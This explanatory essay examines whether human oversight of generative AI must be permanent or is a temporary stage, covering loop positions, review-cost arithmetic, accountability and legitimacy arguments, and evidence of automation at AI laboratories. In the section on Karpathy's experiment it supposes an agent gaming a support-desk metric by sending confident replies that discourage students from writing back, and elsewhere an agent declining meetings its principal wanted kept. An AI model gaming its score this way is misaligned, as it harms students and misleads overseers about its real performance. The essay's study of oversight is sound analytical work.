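# Human oversight of generative AI: permanent requirement or temporary stage

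## What human oversight of generative AI means

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new content, such as text, images, audio or computer code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines it similarly. Familiar examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their mistakes include hallucinations, which are invented or false content presented as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a deadline that no office set.

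The companies behind these chatbots warn users about such errors and advise them to check important answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Regulators and consultancies give organisations similar advice. They are all recommending human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can monitor, check, correct, stop or overrule an AI system. People disagree about whether AI systems will always need oversight or will stop needing it as they improve. Some of that disagreement is only apparent, because people use the same few phrases for different arrangements.

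### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human oversight draws heavily on the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the level of human involvement in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input.

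*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the distinction in a way that also applies to office software. A person in the loop is a gate, so nothing takes effect until that person acts. A person on the loop is a switch, so the process runs by default, but the person can divert or halt it. A simple test is whether work piles up or keeps going out while the person is at lunch.

The University of Kent's blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system for a university's student support desk. The system reads a student's message, gives it a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should handle it. An employee gets a short summary of the case and can accept the draft, change it or pass the case to someone else. This system has a human in the loop because no reply is sent until an employee clicks.

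A human is on the loop when the system sends its replies by itself while a member of staff watches and can hold one back or switch the system off. If nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop, and the first person to discover a wrong reply will probably be the student who acted on it. Some writers add a further position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person "over the loop" when that person sets the objectives and looks only at overall performance, which at the support desk might mean a manager who reads a monthly report.

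The labels describe only a person's position in the process. Human Rights Watch itself counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter, and one employee watching several hundred replies an hour would be in much the same situation. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to step in. On their account, someone who must approve every output and does so by habit is part of the process and does not oversee it. Most guidance uses the term more loosely and would count that person's work as oversight, though poor. The looser sense is more useful for comparing arrangements, as long as a person's presence isn't taken as evidence that they achieve anything.

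### Three jobs under one phrase

"Human in the loop" also leaves the person's job unclear. In machine learning, the phrase can mean someone who labels training examples, which has little to do with oversight. Within oversight, it can refer to three different jobs.

One form of oversight is reviewing a particular AI output before anyone uses it, as an employee does when reading a drafted reply. The reader can take as long as the queue allows, and a bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it.

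Approving an agent's action is harder. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps, often using other software, instead of returning a single answer. Suppose the support system can also issue refunds and change enrolment records. The person who approves a step now has to judge whether it is safe and appropriate, given what the agent has already done and what it will do next. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this requires following a plan of many steps, keeping track of the agent's current state, and foreseeing consequences that may be costly or impossible to reverse. Repeated requests also lead to what the literature calls "approval fatigue", in which users approve actions without really checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action in a long task impossible by construction. That seems too strong, since a developer can make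 an agent stop and ask at every step. But such an agent would save its user very little work, so in practice somebody has to choose which steps require approval.

The remaining job is to audit a system over time. The auditor reads past outputs, looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a small example, in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. An audit comes too late to help a student who has already received bad advice, but it can reveal a recurring error, such as sending part-time students to the wrong office, that someone reading one draft at a time could easily miss.

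In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, where a designer watches performance across many cases and retrains the model. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Findings about one kind of oversight do not necessarily apply to another. Audits may still work when reviewers miss many errors in single drafts, and a good audit record is no reason to trust the person approving an agent's refunds.

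### Why generated text and code are hard to check

Oversight of AI developed around older systems, which mostly produced a score or a label. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, explain that these systems were manageable because the people who built them had decided in advance what a correct result was, so they could count the errors. They could check whether an image classifier named the right category, or whether a risk score was well calibrated.

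The support desk's system produces both a label and an open-ended output. The label is the category it gives a message, such as "fees" or "housing", and an employee can check it against the message in a few seconds. The open-ended output is the drafted reply. Dozens of different replies would serve equally well, so there is no single correct answer to compare it with. A reply may also mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by recommending the hardship fund without mentioning that applications close on Friday. Code has the same problem to a lesser degree, because programmers can run automatic tests on it, but a program may pass them all and still fail on something nobody thought to test.

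Fluent prose makes errors harder to notice. A muddled paragraph from a tired colleague is a warning that the content may be wrong, but a language model's prose is usually smooth whether the content is right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The concern is silent errors, which are mistakes in output that looks complete and passes the visible checks.

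It therefore helps to distinguish review from verification, which means establishing, by human or automatic means, that an output is correct. An employee can review a reply carefully without verifying anything in it. Relins and Birks argue that for analytical work, real verification means redoing the analysis, so an organisation can have the time savings or the oversight but not both. This is persuasive for a summary of a long case file, because only someone who reads the file can know what the summary left out. It is much less persuasive where checking an output takes less time than producing it, as when a considerate reply takes ten minutes to write but the deadline it gives takes one minute to look up. How much office work is of each kind is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between jobs.

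Authentication, another separate task, means establishing who or what produced a piece of work or a message. A student's essay can be entirely accurate but not the student's own work, and a polished payment request in the finance director's name can be forged.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias means following automated advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a student writes that she is sleeping in her car, but the system labels her message a routine fees question and raises no welfare flag. The employee reviewing the message makes an error of commission by approving the label, and an error of omission by not looking for a welfare problem because no flag appeared.

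Automation complacency means paying less attention to a system because it has usually been right. It overlaps heavily with automation bias, which concerns decisions more than attention, and some researchers would merge the two. Complacency is not simply laziness, because someone who has read two hundred sound drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. That expectation makes a bad draft easy to miss.

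A slower problem is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. This worry goes back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

### The arithmetic of review

Three quantities describe what a reviewer does to a stream of AI outputs. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Leaving false corrections aside for a moment, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

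p × (1 − d)

Here are two cases with 1,000 drafts each. All the numbers are invented.

| | p = 10%, d = 40% | p = 1%, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2 |
| Errors that survive | 60 | 8 |
| Reviews per error caught | 25 | 500 |

This example assumes that people look less carefully when errors are rare, so the reviewer catches a smaller share of the better system's errors. Even so, only 8 errors get past review, compared with 60 for the other system. The better system would let through only 10 with no reviewer at all, so reviewing its output catches just 2 errors, a far lower return on the reviewer's time.

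Whether that return is worth having depends on what an error costs. Review pays when

p × d × L > c + h

where L is the average loss from an error that gets through, c is the cost of checking one output, and h is the average harm per output from false corrections. Suppose that a check costs £1 of staff time and that reviewers never spoil a good draft. At a 10% error rate the desk spends £25 for each error it catches, so review pays if a typical error costs more than that. At a 1% error rate the figure is £500. Few people would spend £500 to stop a reply that gives the wrong opening hours. Wrong advice about a student visa could easily justify it.

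False corrections are easy to forget, and they matter most when the system makes few errors. Suppose reviewers introduce mistakes into 1% of the correct drafts in a batch of 1,000. If the system's error rate is 10%, they catch 40 errors and create 9, which reduces the number of wrong drafts from 100 to 69. If the error rate is 1%, they catch 2 and create about 10, so review raises the number of wrong drafts from 10 to about 18.

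The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but reviewers may well catch the typing slips and miss the silent errors that do the damage, in which case p × d × L overstates the value of their review. It also leaves out volume. If easier drafting leads the desk to send 10,000 replies where it used to send 1,000, a surviving error rate of 0.8% means 80 bad replies, more than the worse system let through. And p itself is hard to measure for open-ended text, for the reasons Relins and Birks give.

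Still, the inequality explains why even some people who want oversight criticize blanket review. The University of Kent post warns that requiring staff to approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations will add a lot of work and very little protection. The obvious remedy is to review only where L is large, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends roughly that, reserving approval of individual decisions for high values and vulnerable people. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can sort cases so neatly in advance. For example, a summary of an incident report may seem like a routine clerical aid, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

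### The positions in dispute

The permanent view holds that trustworthy use of generative AI will always need human oversight. The temporary view holds that people need to review AI output only until the systems, or automatic checks on them, are reliable enough. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The false-assurance view holds that a required human reviewer often fails and hides risk by seeming to control it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green's charge that oversight policies give agencies "a loophole" for adopting flawed algorithms.

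These positions address two different questions, whether review reduces error and whether a person must answer for the result. The first is factual and depends on p, d, f and the costs, while the second is normative and can't be settled by a catch rate. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes. Someone can also consistently believe that review lowers the error rate and that nobody needs to sign off on a translated lunch menu.

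Being responsible for a result is also different from reading it. The head of the support desk can be responsible for thousands of replies she never saw, much as she is already responsible for what her staff write. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, worries about the reverse, where a person reads everything but has no power to change it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability. The EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, so whether the oversight works is partly a legal matter. But a falling error rate would not satisfy someone who thinks that a student refused hardship money is owed a human being who can be made to explain why.

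## The case that human oversight must stay

Many people who think human oversight must be permanent believe it would be needed even if AI became reliable. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* calls keeping a human in the loop "not a temporary safeguard" but a moral decision. The article quotes Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies the use of language models in assessing trainee doctors: "I don't think we should ever replace the human in these decisions."

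Four arguments support this view. They concern who answers for a bad output, who knows what the output was for, what people owe to someone whose case they decide, and how far good average performance can be trusted in an unfamiliar case. The arguments rest on different premises and call for different kinds of oversight, though writers often treat them as one.

### Someone has to answer

The accountability argument starts from what people owe each other after a harm. If an automated support desk gives a student the wrong visa deadline and she loses her place, somebody owes her an explanation, and probably an apology and some money. Software can't owe her any of these. It has no money, punishing it would achieve nothing, and an apology it generates commits nobody to anything. So a person must be responsible for the output. Queen's University likewise says that people take responsibility and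 automated systems don't.

But naming a person is not enough to make her responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. Responsibility is usually easy to assign with ordinary machines. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

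Machines that learn fit neither case. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

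Most chatbots do not keep learning while they answer, so the lift example fits them imperfectly. However, Matthias also pointed out that people can only infer what a neural network has learned by testing it, which is also true of language models. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap" that arises when a generative agent represents a user but acts so independently that the user knows less about what it does and has less control over it.

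The obvious fix is for an expert to check every output and accept responsibility for it. Matthias dismissed this in a footnote because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That argument doesn't always hold for generative AI, since some replies are much faster to check than to write. A worse problem is that an employee who approves several hundred replies an hour has little more control than the executive waiting for the lift. Blaming her would make her what some writers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

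Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to say how much control is enough. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons, and they gave it two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that if either were different, its behaviour would be different too.
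- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The support desk could easily have the same gap. The supplier's engineers might know that the model invents deadlines, while the head of the desk, who would have to answer for a wrong one, does not.

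Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Being in the loop is not sufficient on this account, since someone can press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. It is also unnecessary, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. The theory therefore supports permanent human responsibility but not permanent review.

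### Whether liability is enough

The best objection to the accountability argument is that a firm can be liable for outputs that nobody read. Manufacturers already pay for injuries from defective products, even when no employee inspected the item that failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some forms of legal responsibility, including strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal control over events. A firm could therefore send a million AI-written letters, insure itself, and compensate anyone harmed by the bad ones. The student with the wrong visa deadline would get her money, perhaps sooner than if she had to prove that a reviewer was careless. The firm would also have a reason to reduce errors by whatever means worked best, which might not be human review.

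This is a strong answer to the question of who pays. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a firm can owe compensation even when no one has done wrong. He himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes liability from answerability, a duty to explain and justify what happened. In its example, the leader of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent declines so many meetings that one student is left without supervision, and the leader never approved any of the refusals individually. On this view, the student is owed an explanation and a justification, not only money.

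On their account, she still owes the student an answer. She may be able to justify the refusals, or she may admit that her instructions were poor and explain why she could not reasonably have known. She cannot leave the matter with the agent. More controversially, this holds even if her instructions were faultless. The philosopher David Shoemaker ties answerability to a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against acting, and nobody has that chance when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance, when she could take precautions against harms of that type, and that this is enough to make her answerable, though not blameworthy.

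The distinction seems right. A firm can pay a claim without explaining anything, and many people who complain to an institution want the explanation more than the payment. But accepting the reply means giving up the idea that somebody must read each output. Baum and colleagues think that reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They ask the leader to set its goals and limits beforehand, specify when it must stop and consult her, and then inspect its records and revise her instructions. They think nobody should deploy a system for high-risk work if it can't support this.

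If the objection holds completely, humans need only set the goals and bear the liability. If the reply succeeds, as it probably does, they must also inspect and explain the results.

Punishment is a harder case for the objection, because compensation does not satisfy people who think someone deserves to suffer for a wrong. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys this literature, credits John Danaher with an analysis of these "retribution gaps" in criminal law. Adding a reviewer doesn't obviously close them, because punishing her for an error she could not have caught is the injustice that worried Matthias.

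### What nobody wrote down

The argument from purpose begins with the fact that any check needs a standard. For most outputs, the standard is what somebody wanted, which the instructions never fully state. Ali Etemad, an engineer, gave an example from work on fairness in an interview with Queen's University. A developer can make a model equally accurate for two groups by making it less accurate for the group it serves better, "but that's not really what we want". An automatic check that only compared the two groups' scores would pass the result.

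Baum and colleagues provide the fullest version of the argument. In their example, a research leader never told her agent that supervising students takes priority over routine meetings. A human assistant would have picked this up from conversation or from working in a university, but she cannot count on an agent to do so. She may not have known she had this priority until she saw a week in which supervision requests were displaced. In other cases she has no view until the agent has to choose between two considerations and her reaction shows her which matters more to her. Inspecting the agent's output is therefore partly how she works out what she wants, and a machine can't check that output against an intention she hasn't yet formed.

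A system that had read ten years of someone's email might still predict her intentions and reactions fairly well, as a good assistant does. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on neatly described moral scenarios but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details when a situation includes many irrelevant ones. This is a real weakness, but the evidence concerns particular models, and better ones may not share it.

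Many outputs also have a simple purpose with nothing hidden in it, such as telling a student when the library closes. The argument for human oversight is much stronger for new or open-ended work. Even there, it supports periodic inspection rather than reading each item, since the research leader would have learned nothing from a single postponed meeting.

### A decision from one person to another

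Suppose the support desk's AI system correctly refuses a student hardship money. The argument from legitimacy is that the way she was treated may still be wrong.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) makes the case for keeping human judges. He argues that law respects people by treating them as able to understand rules and guide their own conduct by them. A legal decision fully shows that respect only if the decision-maker reached it because of the rules, can give those reasons to the person affected, takes her arguments into account and stands behind the result. An AI system can't meet the last condition, because it can't commit itself to the law or to anything else. The litigant therefore misses something valuable even when the machine decides her case correctly. Tasioulas draws on Plato's contrast between a slave doctor, who prescribes by trial and error and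 hurries off without explaining, and a free doctor, who talks to his patients and treats them only with their consent.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposing view, that only outcomes matter. He would in principle accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Generative AI makes this proposal much more plausible, since language models are good at writing persuasive prose. Tasioulas answers that a persuasive justification may have had nothing to do with the decision. He discusses Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases from such details as the names of the judges and law firms. A language model could write an elegant legal opinion for every result a system like that produced, but the losing party would be reading reasons that played no part in her defeat.

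Human judges rationalise too, and Tasioulas acknowledges that critics will point this out. He responds that a human judge at least *can* decide for the reasons she gives, so it is sensible to hope that she will.

Product liability doesn't help with this problem. Whoever installed the AI judge can answer for that choice, but Tasioulas points out that answering for a system to everyone it affects is different from deciding one person's case and standing behind the decision. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, add that people should be judged by someone who could one day be in their position, so the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

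The case for keeping human oversight faces serious objections. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automation can make people freer and more equal by removing the discretion that lets officials dominate them.

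Delay is a further difficulty, because a right to a human judge is worth little to someone who will wait many years to see one. Tasioulas himself mentions backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. He claims only that AI judges have a real drawback, to be weighed against their speed and consistency in each setting, and doesn't claim to rule them out everywhere.

The argument applies only when one party imposes a decision on another, as with a failed exam or a refused grant, and not to a marketing slogan. It also does not justify nominal review. An employee who clicks through a queue of refusals has not considered the student's reasons, so her approval adds nothing that Tasioulas values. A right to have someone consider the case afresh, with the power to reverse the decision, would come much closer.

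### A good average and a rare disaster

The remaining argument is that a system's average performance does not show that it is safe in unfamiliar cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies without a mistake on pictures like those it was trained on. It does so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. More testing on similar pictures would only have increased people's confidence in it.

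Even without such hidden flaws, rare failures are difficult to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets one output in 1,000 wrong. Nearly all its errors cost £10, but one in every 1,000 errors costs £1 million. The average loss is about £1.01 per output, and the rare error accounts for £1.00 of it. A test of 10,000 outputs would find about ten errors, with only a 1% chance that any of them was the £1 million kind, so the testers would probably report that the system is 99.9% accurate and that its mistakes cost £10 each.

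To be 95% confident that an expensive error happens less than once in a million outputs, someone would need to check about three million outputs without finding one. Those outputs would also have to come from the same mix of cases as the system's actual use, and nobody can guarantee that for cases nobody has thought of. Matthias made the same point about lifts in a footnote, saying that a statistic about their usual performance is no guarantee against errors.

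All this is reason to be cautious about the machine, but a human reviewer would help only if she noticed what the tests missed. Sometimes she would, since anyone can see that the animal in the snow is a dog. But a reviewer of the hypothetical system above would read about a million outputs for each expensive error, and she might well miss it.

Industries with long experience of automation keep people in supervisory roles. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of generative AI in more than twenty companies, cites airline pilots and nuclear plant operators as examples. This is some evidence that supervision is worth paying for when failures can be catastrophic, although pilots and plant operators have training and tools that few office reviewers get.

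An organisation can also keep the system away from cases it may not handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The support desk could similarly send every message that mentions a visa straight to staff.

### If the AI is better than any reviewer

Suppose an AI system became more accurate than any human reviewer, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. In the earlier arithmetic, the catch rate d would be close to zero while the false-correction rate f would not, so review would make the outputs worse. The argument from rare failures would then lose its factual basis. Its defenders could still fairly ask what evidence would show that the system was more accurate in unfamiliar cases.

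An accurate enough system would weaken the argument from purpose but not eliminate it. The system would infer most of what people leave out of their instructions. When people have not yet made up their minds, it might predict their choice, but the choice would still be theirs, and the research leader is entitled to choose something her agent did not predict.

More accurate AI would not weaken the arguments from accountability and legitimacy, because neither rests on a premise about accuracy. If a system makes one mistake a year, somebody still owes the affected person an explanation, and a student whose application was correctly refused can still object that nobody heard her. *Commentary On John Tasioulas* (2024) reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making "at least for the present". That qualification would suit someone who expects better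 machines to settle the matter, but Tasioulas's reasons would be as strong or as weak in fifty years as they are now.

The arguments that still hold, however, require people in particular roles, not someone to check every output. Accountability requires someone with the authority to set the system's goals, inspect its record, and change it or switch it off. One such person might be responsible for a very large number of outputs. Legitimacy requires a person to hear cases in which an institution exercises power over an individual. The argument for having an employee read each routine reply before it goes out rests mainly on the errors she would catch, so it is the part of the case for permanent oversight that better AI could weaken most.

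## The case that human review is a temporary stage

The view that human review is temporary depends on AI mistakes becoming rare enough. Someone who holds it can agree that a university must always be accountable for its support desk's AI system, and still expect that staff will soon not need to read the replies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made a version of this argument in a February 2026 podcast interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that engineers and AI now do better together than either does alone, but that this "centaur phase" may be "very brief". He cited the precedent of chess, where computers no longer benefit from a human partner.

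In March 2025, the Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* suggested that the technology industry's promise to keep people in the loop might be "just a placeholder". The promise assumes that people make better decisions than AI, but the article pointed out that they sometimes don't.

### Fewer errors to find

People who see human review as temporary expect AI error rates to keep falling. They argue that each check will still take just as long, because a reviewer can't tell in advance which outputs are wrong, so at some point review will catch too few errors to justify the time it takes.

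How soon review stops being worth its cost depends heavily on the work. As an invented example, suppose a support desk's system gets 10% of its replies wrong and that rate halves every year. Checking a reply costs £1, and the reviewer catches 40% of errors and never spoils a good reply. If a typical error costs £100, review saves more than it costs until the error rate falls to 2.5%, after two years. If a typical error costs £10,000, as wrong advice about a visa might, the break-even rate is 0.025%, which takes nearly nine years to reach.

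False corrections can make that date much earlier. Suppose the same reviewer introduces errors into 1% of correct replies. Once the system's error rate falls below about 2.4%, she creates more errors than she catches. High stakes then no longer justify her work, because her mistakes about visas are as serious as the system's. That point arrives in about two years instead of nine. People who defend review because of the seriousness of errors therefore also need to show that reviewers rarely introduce them.

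Human review can also do harm by delaying urgent work. According to Axios, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had never heard anyone oppose using AI to intercept incoming missiles, where a defender has to react very quickly. Few offices face anything that urgent, but waiting for a reviewer also hurts a student who needs an answer before a deadline tonight.

All this assumes that error rates will keep falling and that the harm from a typical error will stay the same as they fall. The second assumption gets less attention and may be weaker.

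### Karpathy's advice and its limit

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works independently, gave the most practical version of the argument that human review is temporary in March 2026. He had built autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent could change one file, had one measurable score to improve, and had a fixed time for each experiment (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). Karpathy left it running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

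Andrej Karpathy, who has two decades of experience, tuned a small model by hand and thought he had done it fairly well. An overnight automated run still found settings he had missed, some of which affected one another, he said in the No Priors podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). He concluded that to get the most from such tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* adds that he thinks researchers at the major laboratories trust their own intuition too much.

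He limited this advice to work with objective measures that are easy to evaluate. Making code run faster without changing what it does is ideal, because a computer can check both the speed and the behaviour. He was much less confident about "softer" work, such as working out what a user meant or when to ask a question. As an example, he said that models can now work on a programming task for hours, but when asked for a joke they still tell the one they told three or four years ago, about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up. He attributed this to laboratories training models on tasks with checkable results, while nobody optimises the jokes.

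Karpathy also warned that the approach "doesn't fully work" yet and that people who push it too far get less done. In the fully automated laboratory he described, people would still sometimes review the accumulated changes and merge them into the main version of the code.

His experiment therefore replaced review with automatic verification, and a person still had to choose the score. Choosing one was easy for model training but would be much harder at the support desk, where a manager might choose the share of messages closed without a follow-up. An agent could raise that share by sending confident replies that discourage students from writing back, with no reviewer to notice. Whether other AI systems could judge such replies well enough is a separate question.

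### Lifts, landings and chess

People have stopped supervising many machines that once needed an operator. The newsletter essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* argues that in each case people stopped checking the machine only after something new could check it for them.

Lifts are the clearest example. According to the essay, the manufacturer Otis automated the operator's job one function at a time, first starting and stopping, then acceleration, then lining up with the floor. Lifts without operators appeared first in private houses, where a mistake did less harm. The task was also very narrow, since a lift travels along one shaft between fixed stops. Passengers could see immediately if a lift had stopped in the wrong place, and mechanical brakes and door locks limited the harm from a failure. Engineers still inspect lifts regularly, so a form of audit remains.

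Generative AI has few of these advantages at the support desk. Students can write about anything, and a wrong visa deadline may go unnoticed for months. Long testing is also difficult because suppliers often replace their models, and a good record for last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's. A university could still copy the lift makers' gradual approach by ending human review of replies about opening hours first and of replies about visas much later.

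Automatic landing is a weaker precedent for ending human review than it sounds. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated hands-off flight over Paris in 1914, and by 1965 an airliner could land itself. The task is again narrow, with a known aircraft approaching a suitably equipped runway, and instruments continuously measure any deviation. Regulators also require approval for the aircraft, the runway and the crew. Automation has moved pilots from in the loop to on the loop, but after half a century of experience they still watch the landing from the cockpit, ready to abandon it.

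Chess best supports the view that human review is temporary. Amodei said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a computer's moves could beat a computer playing alone, but that computers alone have since become stronger than the pair. A person who overrules a much stronger program now usually makes the move worse. The rules of chess are fixed, every game ends in an undisputed result, and programs can play millions of games against each other. A lost game harms no one, so players could test whether the human helped by leaving the human out.

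Some programming resembles chess in these respects, unlike a letter refusing a student hardship money. How closely a piece of code resembles chess depends on how much of its purpose the tests cover.

According to the newsletter, New York installed timers on its traffic lights in the 1920s to save money, and reassigned all but 500 of its 6,000 traffic officers. The timers worked well enough, but an organisation under similar pressure to cut costs could withdraw its human reviewers long before it had evidence that it should.

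### How far review has receded at the laboratories

AI companies use their own products heavily. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does that work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings.

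These are large changes in who writes the code and runs the research. They don't show how much of that work people review, since an engineer could read every line Claude writes or none of them.

According to the newsletter, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in February 2026 that people should still look at the code unless it was only a prototype. In March, Anthropic released a feature in which a team of agents examines each proposed change, and Cherny explained that "reviews were the bottleneck". By June he was waking up to changes that Claude had written and tested overnight, and he described his job as writing the loops that prompt it. This suggests that automatic checks are replacing human reading at Anthropic, though the evidence comes from one enthusiastic user who helps to sell the tool.

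In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

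### Where people still step in

The same OpenAI post contains some of the best evidence that human involvement will not end soon. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says its agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex work.

The figure may overstate or understate the need for human review. It covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier could determine, and tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier to automate. But an intervention does not necessarily mean that a person caught an error, since some researchers may have changed their minds or added a detail they had forgotten to mention. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

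In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do research with little human involvement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

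The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Human help was mostly limited to fixing a software bug, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. But the agents lacked judgement about the research. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

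Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances, so these successes are hard to interpret.

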